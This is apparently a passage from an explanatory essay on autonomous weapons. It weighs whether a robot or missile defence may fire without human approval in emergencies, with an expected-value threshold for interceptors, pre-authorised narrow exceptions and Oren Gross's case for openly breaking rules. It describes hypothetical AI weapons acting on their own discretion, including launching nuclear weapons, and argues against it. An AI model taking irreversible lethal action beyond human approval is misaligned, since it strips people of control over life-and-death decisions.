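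If a robot could fire only with local human approval, soldiers would sometimes die because they were all wounded or too busy to approve anything. Supporters of discretion could argue for letting the robot fire at anyone who approaches in such an emergency. That might save the soldiers, but it might also kill a returning patrol, a fighter trying to surrender or villagers running from the battle. The soldiers' danger does not make the robot any better at telling these people from attackers. Requiring local human approval would still be the better rule unless the robot could reliably make these distinctions.

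### A suspected nuclear launch

The emergency in the third case involves separate decisions about whether to fire interceptors at the incoming missile and whether to retaliate. The threshold for nuclear retaliation was 99% in the illustration above, and the threshold for firing interceptors is far lower.

Suppose that a missile would kill 100,000 people if the defence did not fire. Firing at a false track wastes money, and a rival might mistake the interceptor for an attack. If firing at a false track had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, it would cause 100 expected deaths. The defence should then fire if the probability that the track is a real missile is above 100/100,100, or about 0.1%, so quite weak evidence is enough.

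The missile-defence hypothetical put to Amodei is little help in judging fully autonomous weapons in general. Missile defence has one of the strongest claims to an exception, because the target has nobody aboard and could destroy a city if it isn't intercepted. Even then, a person could probably approve the shot, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. An exception for missile defence would not justify one for a swarm of drones that hunts people, let alone for a nuclear launch.

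### Narrow exceptions authorised in advance

As a middle option between a flat ban and open discretion, officials can define an exception before an emergency. The exception would specify which restriction it lifts, what observable event triggers it, who may invoke it and when it ends. Defining it in advance gives people time to debate it, test the trigger against old radar tracks and consult a lawyer. It also allows a named officer to sign the rule and be accountable for it.

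This position is consistent with most of the premises on both sides. Its main weakness, as Johnson's change to the nuclear instructions shows, is that an order written for an emergency can stay in a safe for years while its assumptions go out of date. An expiry date would force somebody to review it. Publishing the general terms would let Congress and allies object, but the exact speeds and ranges would have to remain secret, or an enemy could design attacks around them.

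An exception written in advance also fails when nobody foresaw the case. In his 2003 article *Chaos and Rules*, law professor Oren Gross argued that government officials may have to break the law in an extreme emergency, but should do so openly and let the public decide afterwards whether to excuse or punish them. This keeps the rule intact, without a vague exception that anyone could invoke. Critics reply that a frightened public will excuse almost anything.

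Gross's proposal works for weapons only if the designer has left a physical way to break the rule, such as a sealed switch that records its use. Such a switch may be sensible for a limit on a ship's gun, because a captain who breaks the seal can still stop the gun a few seconds later. The designer should not include a switch that allows an AI to launch nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch could not be corrected afterward and a person can make the decision instead.
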